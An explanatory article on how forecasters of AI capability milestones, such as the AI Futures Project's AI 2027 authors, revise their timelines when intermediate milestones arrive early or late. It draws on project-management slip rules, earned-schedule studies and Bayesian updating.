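# Revising AI capability timelines when predicted milestones arrive early or late

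## What a timeline forecast says, and when a milestone counts as early or late

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will first have some stated capability, such as the ability to do all the programming at a company that develops AI. Most forecasters predict a sequence of these milestones. When one arrives earlier or later than predicted, they have to decide how much, if at all, to change the dates they predicted for the remaining ones.

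AI 2027 is a narrative scenario in which AI takes over coding at the leading AI company in 2027, and AI research soon afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. Over the following months their forecasts moved later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (the date by which he thought its arrival 50% likely) went from 2028 at publication to December 2030 in January 2026. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, then moved his median for the full automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that of his co-author Eli Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts a little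 more in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the full automation of AI research would probably come in 2027 after all. Their main reason was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluation group with access to the company's internal data.

Whether those movements were too large, too small or about right depends first on what the dates stood for.

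### Timelines as probability distributions

Strictly, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a capability first exists, and any single date is a summary of it. In August 2026 Lifland forecast when an Automated Coder (AC) would first exist, meaning an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. He gave a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His 10% date was 31 months before his median, while his 90% date was more than 40 years after it.

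Most timelines have a long right-hand tail, because a future milestone can't arrive before today, but a war, a chip shortage, a new law or an unforeseen technical obstacle can delay it for decades. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its uncertainty, the project replied that it should on average, but that news pointing to later dates might widen it by spreading the probability over more years of the tail.

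An invented curve with the same 10% and 50% points as Lifland's, but a shorter tail, shows how skew makes the usual summaries of a forecast differ. Suppose that on 1 January 2026 a forecaster gives the waiting time to some milestone a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The median wait is m = 4 years, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = 0.8.

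| Summary | Meaning | Waiting time | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | The single most likely date | m × e^(−σ²) = 2.1 years | February 2028 | 21% |
| Median | The date by which arrival is 50% likely | m = 4 years | January 2030 | 50% |
| Mean | The average over all possible dates | m × e^(σ²/2) = 5.5 years | July 2031 | 66% |

A forecaster can therefore truthfully answer "2028", "2030" or "2031" without changing their opinion. The modal date misleads most easily, because even the most likely year on this curve, 2028, has only a 17% chance of being right. Forecasters seldom quote the mean because it depends heavily on the far tail, and it isn't finite for anyone who gives some probability to "never".

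A written scenario tends to follow the mode, since its authors keep asking what is most likely to happen next. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors, explained when AI 2027 came out that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, while 2027 remained his modal year. The post suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed. Lifland gave a similar account in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that the scenario's dates had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began to write.

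A scenario built from the most likely step at every turn can also reach its final event before even its authors' own modal date for that event. Suppose each of three independent stages is most likely to take six months but takes a year on average (a gamma distribution with shape 2). The three modes add up to 18 months, but the most likely total is 30 months and the median total is about 34, because each stage can overrun by much more than it can finish early. A commenter raised this bias in the online discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, replying to an AI 2027 author who had written that the scenario was faster than the team's median and close to most members' modes.

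### Surprise as a percentile

A forecaster who gives a median date expects a 50% chance that the milestone will arrive after it, so a late arrival does not by itself mean the forecast was wrong. A more useful measure of surprise is the percentile of the prior distribution (the one the forecaster held before the news) at which the milestone arrived. If F(t) is the probability the forecaster gave to arrival by date t, a milestone that arrives at t is at percentile 100 × F(t).

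On the invented curve, an arrival two years before the median is more surprising than one two years after it. An arrival in January 2028 falls at the 19th percentile, while one in January 2032 falls at the 69th.

The same date can also surprise one forecaster but not another. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 90% point for AC was April 2030, only three months after Lifland's median. If AC arrives in April 2030, Kokotajlo will have reason to think he was overconfident, while Lifland will have learned very little about his own forecast. Some forecasts are so wide that hardly any date could count against them. In *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the technical companion to AI 2027, Lifland's 80% interval for the arrival of a "superhuman coder" ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

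Bias shows up over many milestones. About half of a well-calibrated forecaster's milestones arrive after their medians, and about a tenth arrive before their 10th percentiles. But a single observation far out in the tail can be strong evidence that something in the forecast was wrong. Percentiles apply to measured quantities as well as dates, and the AI Futures Project encountered a quantity far out in the tail in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment that AI was multiplying the pace of progress at Anthropic by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the model-based forecast of Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by that month.

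### Specifying and resolving a milestone

A percentile means little unless people can agree on when the milestone arrived. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean when they discuss timelines, from the development of an AI with particular capabilities to the death of everyone. The AI Futures Project's record of Kokotajlo's past medians combines a 2020 statement about a "point of no return" with a 2023 statement about automating 99% of remote jobs, so some of the movement in his medians may come from changes in the question.

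To decide whether and when a milestone has happened, a forecaster needs a threshold, a test for it and a rule about which date counts. Lifland and Jurkovic set a high threshold for their "superhuman coder" milestone. A company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Lifland forecast that just the step from human speed and cost to that threshold would take a median of 6.9 months, with an 80% interval from one month to four years. During that time, an observer could fairly say that AI was doing all the coding, even though the milestone would not yet have been reached under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition.

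Whether a milestone counts as late also depends on whether it is dated by when a company has the system internally or by when it releases the system publicly. Lifland and Jurkovic were forecasting the internal date, and they estimated the gap between internal and public models at a median of 1.2 months and possibly as much as six. During that gap, a milestone reached on time would look late to outsiders.

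Loose wording is a worse problem. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but said it would have been better if it were more precise and came with intermediate predictions. The post took a definition from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and used it to restate the prediction in a form that events could prove or refute. Without a testable version, supporters and critics could look at the same AI system in 2027 and disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

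### The measures and milestones in current forecasts

The measure AI forecasters have used most is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours. METR measures time horizons on a suite of software tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic used METR's data to report in the spring of 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months since 2024, though the faster figure rested on few data points. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A horizon means little without its success rate, because an AI that succeeds half the time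 on two-hour tasks will reach 80% only on shorter ones. Lifland and Jurkovic used 80%, which gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a horizon of 15 minutes.

Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A forecaster who treated the pace over the easier range as normal would later see a slowdown even if the underlying rate of progress had not changed. The difficulty of gains at the far end of the scale is even less certain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one parameter in the AI Futures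 Project's simulation model, which governs whether successive doublings get easier, could move the date of AC from 2028 to 2049.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 a year. An index like this depends less on the quirks of any one test, but its points do not translate directly into work done, so a forecaster must also assume what score would amount to an AC.

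Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's or a team's work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 over the older model. Estimates of uplift over working with no AI vary widely. For coding in early 2026, Lifland and colleagues considered a METR study that found between 1.04 and 1.2, with a known downward bias, and a survey of Anthropic's staff with an average of 4. Kokotajlo settled on 2. If someone had named "a coding uplift of 2" as a milestone, whether it had arrived would have depended on which of these sources they used. Speeding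 up overall progress 1.7-fold also takes much more than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because research needs computing power as well as people.

The later milestones in these forecasts are stages in automating AI research and then other work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives each of them an everyday description and a formal test.

| Milestone | In plain words | Formal test |
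|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would keep it in preference to all its human software engineers | With 5% of the company's computing power, codes as productively on its own as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI | Qualifies as an AC and, with 1% of the computing power, chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best |
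| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months' preparation, could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |

All three tests are thought experiments about placing the AI in the world as it was when the authors wrote. No company is likely to run one, so forecasters will have to judge from indirect evidence whether a milestone has arrived, and they may disagree by months. AC is also an easier target than the superhuman coder it replaced, because it does not require thirtyfold speed and numbers. Comparing a 2025 forecast for the superhuman coder with a 2026 forecast for AC will therefore understate how far the forecast has slipped.

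### Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown

A forecast date can describe when the forecaster expects a milestone to arrive, or when it would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if there is no deliberate slowdown, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would push it past that date. The overall chance that AC arrives by then is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. The forecaster could publish either number while holding the same beliefs.

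Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of the authors explicitly assumed there would be none. Lifland and colleagues then decided that all their forecasts would be conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow development, that condition fails, and a late AC would not count against the forecast.

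### A revision misread

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his prediction. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the same text the Guardian had run, said that he and his co-authors now expected autonomous coding in "the early 2030s, as opposed to 2027". The apparent delay of about five years comes from comparing two different statistics. The 2027 date was the authors' old modal year. The new date, as the AI Futures Project pointed out in its correction, was their model's output with every parameter at its median value, which need not match either the mode or the median of the full distribution. The reports also attributed to Kokotajlo results based on Lifland's parameters, which the website showed by default. The group conceded that it had not made its old medians or its new mode easy to find.

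Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller shift. Kokotajlo's median for general intelligence had moved two to three years later since publication. Lifland's had gone from 2030 for the superhuman coder to mid-2032 for the somewhat easier AC. Little of the change came from milestones arriving late. With median parameters, the AI Futures Project's new model put the superhuman coder five years later than one version of its old model had. The group attributed about 0.6 of those years to slower progress than expected in the 80% time horizon. Most of the rest came from changes to the model and its assumptions, especially a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

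A forecast is harder to revise when the news comes from events in the world. Suppose a forecaster has a distribution for the date of each milestone in a sequence, and one milestone arrives at the 85th percentile of its distribution. How far should the forecaster move the date of the target milestone, the later one whose date they most want to know?

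## How project managers carry a delay forward

When one stage of a project finishes late, project managers have to re-estimate when the whole project will finish, much as forecasters revise AI timelines after a late milestone. Project managers' rules for this are simpler than working with a probability distribution. People who follow AI forecasts often apply one of these rules without noticing, for instance when they add six months to every date in a scenario because its first event came six months late.

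### Two readings of one delay

Frederick Brooks, who had run the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gives a classic example in his book on software management, *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). A manager estimates that a job needs 12 man-months, where a man-month is the work one person does in a month. The manager assigns three people to the job for four months and sets a measurable milepost at the end of each month. The team takes two months to reach the first milepost.

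If the manager underestimated only the first part of the job, nine man-months of work remain, so the three people need three more months and finish at the end of month 5, one month late. If the manager underestimated every part by the same proportion, 18 man-months remain, so the team needs six more months and finishes at the end of month 8, four months late. The manager cannot yet tell which is true.

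Suppose a plan puts a milestone at time p and the target at time T, both measured from the start of the project, and the milestone arrives at time a. If only the first part of the estimate was wrong, the fixed-slip rule moves every later date by the observed delay or advance, a − p, so the target moves to T + (a − p). If the whole estimate was wrong, the proportional-slip rule multiplies every remaining interval by the ratio of actual to planned time so far, a/p, so the target moves to T × a/p.

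Fixed slip: new target date = T + (a − p)

Proportional slip: new target date = a + (T − p) × a/p, which simplifies to T × a/p

Brooks was mainly worried about managers who keep the old deadline and hire more people. On paper, finishing in four months would take four and a half people if only the first part was underestimated, and nine if the whole estimate was too low. But experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, and the team has to divide up the job again, so the project ends up at least as late as before. He summed this up as Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The manager should instead reduce the task or reschedule. For rescheduling, Brooks passed on the advice of P. Fagg, a hardware engineer, to "take no small slips", meaning that the new schedule should allow enough time to avoid rescheduling again.

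The advice makes most sense when the whole estimate was low and the manager keeps applying the fixed-slip rule. The mileposts then arrive in months 2, 4 and 6, and the manager promises completion in month 5, then 6, then 7, but the team finishes in month 8. By the second revision, an observer could have guessed the direction of the third. A forecaster should avoid that pattern too, but shouldn't copy the manager's remedy of adding spare time. A manager may want a date that the team will almost certainly meet, whereas a median date should be too early half the time.

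### A milestone in month 12 and a target in month 48

Suppose a forecaster expects an intermediate milestone in month 12 and the target milestone in month 48. In one case the intermediate milestone arrives six months late, in month 18. In another it arrives four months early, in month 8.

| Rule | Assumption about the 36 months between milestone and target | Target if the milestone arrives in month 18 | Target if it arrives in month 8 |
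|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the date | Later progress exactly cancels the surprise | Month 48 | Month 48 |
| Fixed slip | They take as long as planned | Month 54 | Month 44 |
| Proportional slip | They stretch or shrink in the same ratio as the first stage | Month 72 | Month 32 |

Holding the date after a milestone arrives late assumes that progress will speed up sharply. The first 12 months of planned progress took 18 months, which is two-thirds of the planned pace. The remaining 36 months of planned progress would have to fit into 30 months, which is 1.2 times the planned pace. The pace would therefore have to rise by 80%.

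American defence analysts make a similar comparison to test promises about cost. *Cost Performance Index Stability* (Christensen and Heise, 1993) gives the example of the A-12, a stealth bomber for the US Navy. When the work was 48% complete, the contractors had done 76 cents' worth of budgeted work for every dollar spent. To finish within the budget, they would have needed to do $1.22 worth per dollar from then on. The government ended the contract in January 1991, when projected costs were $1 billion over the contract price.

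The proportional-slip rule is very sensitive to early milestones. Each month of delay or advance at month 12 moves the target by T/p, or four months. If the plan had put the milestone in month 36, the same six-month delay would have moved the target by only eight months, from month 48 to month 56. The rule also multiplies small errors in dating an early milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated a 1.2-month gap between internal and public models, so a forecaster who predicted the internal date of the month-12 milestone but recorded the public one would push the target back by almost five months because of that mismatch alone.

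Other rules are possible. For example, if the remaining interval stretches by 25%, half as much as the first stage did, the target arrives in month 63.

### When a delay reaches the end date

Both rules treat a job as a single line of work. Most large jobs are networks in which some tasks run side by side and others have to wait. In the critical path method, a planner lists the tasks, how long each will take and which ones must finish before others can start. The longest chain of dependent tasks is the critical path, and its length sets the earliest date the job can finish. A task off that path has float, the time it can slip without delaying the end. *The earned schedule* (Anbari, 2012) described forecasting a project's completion date with this method as common practice.

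Suppose the target in month 48 needs two strands of work. Strand A contains the month-12 milestone and finishes in month 48. Strand B, the construction of a building the project needs, finishes in month 45, so it has three months of float. For simplicity, each surprise shifts its own strand by a fixed number of months.

| What happens | Strand A finishes | Strand B finishes | Target | Effect on the target |
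|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | Month 48 | Month 45 | Month 48 | None |
| A runs 6 months late | Month 54 | Month 45 | Month 54 | 6 months later |
| A runs 4 months early | Month 44 | Month 45 | Month 45 | 3 months earlier |
| B runs 6 months late | Month 48 | Month 51 | Month 51 | 3 months later |
| B runs 4 months early | Month 48 | Month 41 | Month 48 | None |

A delay on the critical path delays the target by the same amount, while a delay on strand B affects the target only once it exceeds the float. An advance on strand A brings the target forward only until strand B becomes the critical path. If both strands had been due in month 48, an advance on just one of them would not have brought the target forward.

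The same asymmetry makes a plan too optimistic even if the estimate for each strand is unbiased. Suppose both strands are due in month 48, and each is equally likely to finish four months early or four months late, independently of the other. Each strand is on time on average, but the job finishes early only if both strands do. The chance of that is 25%, so the job finishes two months late on average. If four independent strands each have a 50% chance of finishing by a certain date, all four will be ready by then only 6% of the time. A forecaster who estimates a median date for each requirement and uses the latest one as the median for the target will usually predict too early a date.

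In a single chain of tasks, by contrast, an early finish on one can make up for a late finish on another. Brooks still thought long chains were dangerous because the chance that every task goes well becomes tiny. If each of 20 tasks has a 90% chance of finishing on time, there is only a 12% chance that none slips. An early finish also helps only if the next team can start early, and often it can't because its members are busy elsewhere or the parts have not arrived.

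Sometimes a team has no early finish to pass on because it has used up its spare time. According to Parkinson's law, named after the historian C. Northcote Parkinson, work expands to fill the time available. Suppose each of 12 tasks in a chain is equally likely to need a month less or a month more than estimated, but a team with a month to spare always uses it. The average task then finishes half a month late and the chain finishes six months late on average, although the estimates were right on average.

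### Earned value and earned schedule

Many managers of large contracts use earned value management to track progress between milestones as well as at them. The planner gives each task a budgeted cost. The planned value (PV) at any date is the budgeted cost of all the work due by then, and the earned value (EV) is the budgeted cost of the work completed. Dividing EV by PV gives a schedule performance index, which the manager can use to project how long the project will take.

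Schedule performance index = EV / PV

Projected duration = planned duration / schedule performance index

If the 48-month plan spreads its budget evenly, 37.5% of the work is due by month 18. A team that only then reaches the month-12 milestone has done 25%. Its index is 0.67 and its projected duration is 72 months, the same as under the proportional-slip rule. But suppose the planner expected a slow start, with 10% of the budgeted work due by month 12 and 20% by month 18. The index is then 0.5 and the projected duration is 96 months. The milestone is six months late in both cases, so the extra two years come entirely from how the planner distributed the budget.

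*Improving Project Estimates at Completion through Progress-Based Performance Factors* (Ottaviani, De Marco and colleagues, 2024) explains that the index also becomes unreliable near the end of a late project. Planned value stops rising at the deadline, when it equals the whole budget. Earned value reaches the same figure when the team finishes, so the index returns to 1 however late the project is.

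Earned schedule avoids the problem by measuring progress in time instead of money. The earned schedule (ES) is the time by which the plan called for the work now complete to be done. Dividing it by the actual time (AT) gives a new index, which is 12/18, or 0.67, in the example. The manager then projects the finish from the planned duration (PD) and an assumed pace for the remaining work, where 1 is the planned pace.

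Projected duration = AT + (PD − ES) / assumed pace

With an assumed pace of 1, the fixed-slip rule gives 18 + 36, or month 54. The proportional-slip rule sets the assumed pace equal to the index, which gives 18 + 36/0.67, or month 72. Researchers who test earned-schedule formulas on finished projects therefore compare the two rules.

The fixed-slip rule has been more accurate than the proportional-slip rule. *Project Regularity* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) applied both to 23 real projects from a Ghent University database that covers construction, information technology, events and other work. It compared forecasts made at several stages of each project with the actual duration. The fixed-slip rule's average error was 8.2% on projects whose plans built up value at a steady rate and 8.8% on the others, compared with 15.0% and 18.5% for the proportional-slip rule.

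Ottaviani and colleagues tested 71 formulas on 65 construction projects, making forecasts at every 5% of progress. Fixed slip missed by an average of 12% of the planned duration and proportional slip by 24%. The gap was wider on root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight. Fixed slip scored 0.17 and proportional slip 0.56, so proportional slip was sometimes very badly wrong. The 65 projects also came from the Ghent database, and the two samples probably overlap, so the second study adds less evidence than 65 new projects would.

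Ottaviani and colleagues also tried formulas that start close to fixed slip and move towards proportional slip as the work advances. When projects were 25% complete, the most accurate of the 71 formulas raised the earned-schedule index to a power equal to the fraction of the plan completed. In the running example, the assumed pace becomes 0.67 to the power 0.25, or 0.90, which puts the target in month 58. If the milestone arrives in month 8 instead, the target falls at about month 40.5. Some of the top formula's advantage is due to luck, since it was picked from 71, and over all stages the best blend, which used a cost index, beat fixed slip by only 11.6% to 11.8%. Still, the result suggests a manager a quarter of the way through a project should carry forward only a small part of the early pace.

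Fixed slip probably does well partly because managers respond to a delay by moving people onto late tasks, dropping features and chasing suppliers, which keeps later stages from falling behind at the same rate. The early index is also noisy, because one late delivery can double the length of a short first stage without affecting anything that follows.

Both rules can go wrong when tasks run in parallel, because earned value counts all completed work, whether or not it is on the critical path. Among the steadily paced projects that Batselier and Vanhoucke studied, the average error across all their forecasting formulas was 22.5% for projects with mostly parallel tasks and 11.9% for those with mostly sequential tasks, though each group was small.

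### Whether early performance persists

Studies of American defence contracts seem to point the other way. They examine the cost performance index, which is the budgeted cost of completed work divided by its actual cost. Petter, Ritschel and White describe the "stability rule", a rule of thumb among defence analysts that the cumulative index changes little once a contract is 20% complete. If schedules behaved the same way, the proportional-slip rule would be the right one after the first fifth of a project.

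Christensen and Heise tested the rule on 155 contracts from 44 programmes, with work done between 1971 and 1991 on products ranging from submarines to software. They called an index stable if its highest and lowest values from a given point onwards differed by less than 0.2. The index was stable from the halfway point in 153 of the contracts, and from the 20% point in 134.

Those numbers are less impressive than they look, because a cumulative index includes all earlier performance. A contract might run at an index of 0.8 for the first fifth of the work and then keep exactly to budget. Its cumulative index would end at 0.95, a change of only 0.15, so the contract would count as stable even though its early inefficiency had stopped completely and the fixed-slip rule would have forecast its final cost perfectly. Christensen and Heise recognised that the index stabilises largely because it is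 cumulative. When they calculated it separately for each three-month period in the second half of the work, only 10 of the 155 contracts were stable. For six-month periods, only 50 were.

The direction in which the cumulative index changed is better evidence that overruns persist. It usually fell as contracts went on, including on 16 of the 18 contracts whose index became stable at the 20% point. The index can fall only if later work overruns its budget by more than the earlier work did. Christensen and Heise therefore treated a forecast based on the current index as a minimum for the final cost. A proportional correction for early overruns was, if anything, too small on these contracts.

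Later research found that the index took longer to stabilise in other kinds of work. Clayson, Thal and White (2018) found in *Cost performance index stability* that the index for environmental clean-up projects did not stabilise until 41% of the way through their duration. *Analyzing Stability of Estimates at Completion*, an article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #108*, found that forecasts for long defence development programmes did not come within 10% of the final cost and stay there until the programmes were about 70% complete. Earlier studies of defence contracts had put that point at 50% to 55% for forecasts based on the cost index.

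Costs and dates can also diverge on the same project, since a manager may spend extra money to stay on schedule. This research therefore gives little support for projecting the early pace forward in full when a forecaster's milestone falls a quarter of the way to the target. The Ghent projects are closer to the forecaster's problem because they were used to test dates, but most of them lasted months rather than years and involved familiar kinds of building work.

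### Correcting a plan before work starts

If plans of a certain kind usually run late, a planner can allow for that at the beginning. Reference-class forecasting, which the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed for large public works, starts with similar past projects rather than the details of the new one. The planner works out how far each past project overran its original estimate and uses the distribution of those overruns to adjust the new estimate. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared the method with earned-value formulas and computer simulations on real projects and found it the most accurate for both time and cost.

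Suppose similar plans have typically taken 1.3 times as long as expected. The planner moves the milestone from month 12 to month 15.6 and the target from month 48 to month 62.4. An arrival in month 18 is then 2.4 months late. Fixed slip moves the target to about month 65, and proportional slip moves it to month 72, as before. Correcting for optimism at the outset makes the later revision much smaller and brings the two rules' target dates closer together.

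A planner can easily count the same optimism twice, however. Stretching the corrected interval of 46.8 months by 18/12, the ratio from the uncorrected plan, would wrongly put the target in month 88. The corrected plan already allows for some delay, so only delay beyond that is a reason to revise it further.

The method needs many similar past cases, and AI forecasters have few. Project managers can look at hundreds of finished bridges and railways, but nobody has yet built an AI that can do all the work of a company's researchers. A forecaster therefore has to use cases from other technologies or earlier AI forecasts about different milestones.

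### How well the comparison fits AI

A project manager knows roughly what the finished job will contain, but AI forecasters don't know how much work lies between one milestone and the next, and this is often what they disagree about most. The earned-schedule formula treats the remaining 36 months as known and adjusts only for how fast the team will get through them. If a late milestone also shows that the forecaster misunderstood the remaining problem, neither rule gives the right correction.

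One likely reason fixed slip works on building projects is that managers move staff onto late tasks. Nobody at an AI company does this because an outsider's prediction is running late. Companies do respond to their own delays and to their competitors, but their aims may not match the forecaster's milestone. For example, a company that finds one capability hard to reach may turn to another that sells better.

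The largest difference may be in resources. Both of Brooks's answers depend on the team staying at three people, whereas the money, computing power and staff that go into AI have grown quickly. Suppose the amount of work done each month doubles every year. The total by month t is then proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, so if a plan puts a milestone in month 12 and the target in month 48, the milestone should need 1 unit of work and the target 15. If the milestone arrives in month 18, it needed 1.83 units. The two readings of the delay now give quite different dates, rounded here to the nearest month.

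| What the forecaster got wrong | Resources | Target if the milestone arrives in month 18 | Target if it arrives in month 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the work before the milestone | Constant | Month 54 | Month 44 |
| Only the work before the milestone | Doubling every year | Month 49 | Month 48 |
| All the work, in the same proportion | Constant | Month 72 | Month 32 |
| All the work, in the same proportion | Doubling every year | Month 58 | Month 40 |

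With resources growing that fast, the 0.83 units of extra work that took six months at the start take less than one month near the end. Even if the forecaster underestimated everything by 83%, the target slips by only 10 months instead of 24. Fast growth also shrinks the effect of an early milestone. But the calculation assumes that twice the resources do twice the work, which Brooks's law gives reason to doubt. It also assumes that the growth continues. If a lack of investment or electricity stops it in month 30, the remaining work will take much longer than the table shows.

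Dependencies carry over to AI better than fixed scope does. Training a large model requires chips, a data centre, electricity and an idea worth trying. If a software milestone arrives early but the data centre for the next model is still under construction, the advance may stop there, just as an advance on strand A stopped at strand B. A late software milestone may not delay the next model if the data centre was going to be later still. The forecaster has to work out whether the milestone was on the critical path to the target, which is hard because companies keep most of their plans secret. Parkinson's law is probably weaker in AI than in construction, because a company racing its competitors has good reason to use an early result immediately.

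Competition also reverses the asymmetry between delays and advances. A timeline depends on the fastest company because only the first arrival counts, whereas a project with several strands depends on the slowest strand. Suppose one company is due to reach the target in month 48 and a rival in month 51. If the leader slips by six months, the rival reaches the target first, only three months late. If the leader is four months early, the target is reached four months early. This asymmetry applies when a surprise affects one company rather than something they all need. A chip shortage would delay both companies, so the rival could not make up for the leader's delay.

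The project rules also don't account for how confident the forecaster was. An arrival in month 18 might fall at the 95th percentile of one forecaster's distribution and the 60th of another's, yet fixed slip gives both month 54 and proportional slip gives both month 72. Each forecaster needs to estimate how much of the six-month delay came from a shared pace factor, the part of a delay that also affects all the later milestones. They can use Bayesian updating to estimate this from what they believed beforehand.

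## Bayesian updating from one milestone to the next

The fixed-slip and proportional-slip rules both fix in advance how much of a delay carries over to later milestones. A forecaster can instead calculate this with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis after an observation. The result depends on how sure the forecaster was about the overall pace of progress, and on how often a single milestone comes early or late for reasons unrelated to that pace.

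### A fast world and a slow world

Brooks's two readings of a delay can serve as rival hypotheses. In a fast world, the forecaster's plan was sound, so the intermediate milestone typically takes 12 months and the target another 36. In a slow world, everything takes 50% longer, so the milestone typically takes 18 months and the target another 54. In either world, luck can make a single milestone arrive early or late. Suppose the forecaster is initially 75% confident in the fast world, and the milestone then arrives in month 18.

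Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A 75% chance is the same as odds of 3 to 1.

Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds are the forecaster's odds before and after the news. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the news is under one hypothesis than under the other. If luck typically moves a milestone by about a third, the chance of an arrival in month 18 is about 7.4% in the slow world and 3.0% in the fast world. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.5 in favour of the slow world. The prior odds of 3 to 1 on the fast world fall to about 1.2 to 1, a 55% chance.

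If the forecaster is in the fast world, the delay was bad luck and the target should arrive around month 54, as under the fixed-slip rule. In the slow world, it should arrive around month 72, as under the proportional-slip rule. Weighting the two dates by the updated probabilities of the two worlds gives month 62.

The forecaster still thinks the fast world is slightly more likely, even though the milestone arrived in month 18, exactly when it was due in the slow world. This is reasonable because six-month delays are fairly common in the fast world, but the conclusion depends heavily on how common they are. If random variation in milestone dates were half as large, the likelihood ratio would be about 39 in favor of the slow world, and the forecaster's confidence in the fast world would drop to 7%. If the variation were twice as large, the ratio would be less than 1.3, and the forecaster would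 still be 70% confident in the fast world.

### Splitting a delay into two parts

Progress could run at any pace, not just two. A more general model takes the logarithm of the ratio between the actual and predicted length of each interval between milestones. On this scale, taking twice as long as predicted and taking half as long are equally large surprises in opposite directions. The model then divides the surprise into two parts.

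log(actual interval / predicted interval) = shared pace factor + milestone-specific error

The shared pace factor, which would include a general shortage of computing power, is the same for every interval, including those still to come. The milestone-specific error affects only one interval, as when a company postpones a single release. Both follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations s for the shared factor and e for the error. If s is 0.4, the forecaster thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the shared factor will make intervals between 0.67 and 1.49 times as long as predicted. If e is 0.3, the error has a two-thirds chance of multiplying an interval by between 0.74 and 1.35.

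The forecaster can see only the sum of the two parts, so they have to estimate the shared factor, g, from the log ratios x₁ to xₖ of the k milestones that have arrived. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of g is proportional to its prior density times the likelihood of each observation given g.

exp(−g² / 2s²) × exp(−(x₁ − g)² / 2e²) × … × exp(−(xₖ − g)² / 2e²)

A product of bell curves in g is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak. The peak lies where the slope of the exponent is zero. If x̄ is the average of the log ratios, this happens where:

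g / s² = k(x̄ − g) / e²

Solving for g gives the posterior mean.

Posterior mean of g = w × x̄, where w = k·s² / (k·s² + e²)

The weight w is the fraction of the average surprise that the forecaster should carry forward. It rises with s, because a forecaster who was unsure of the overall pace has more to learn about it, and falls as e rises, because a noisy milestone is weak evidence about that pace.

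For a single milestone planned for time p that arrives at time a, with a target planned for time T, the new median date is:

New target date = a + (T − p) × (a/p)^w

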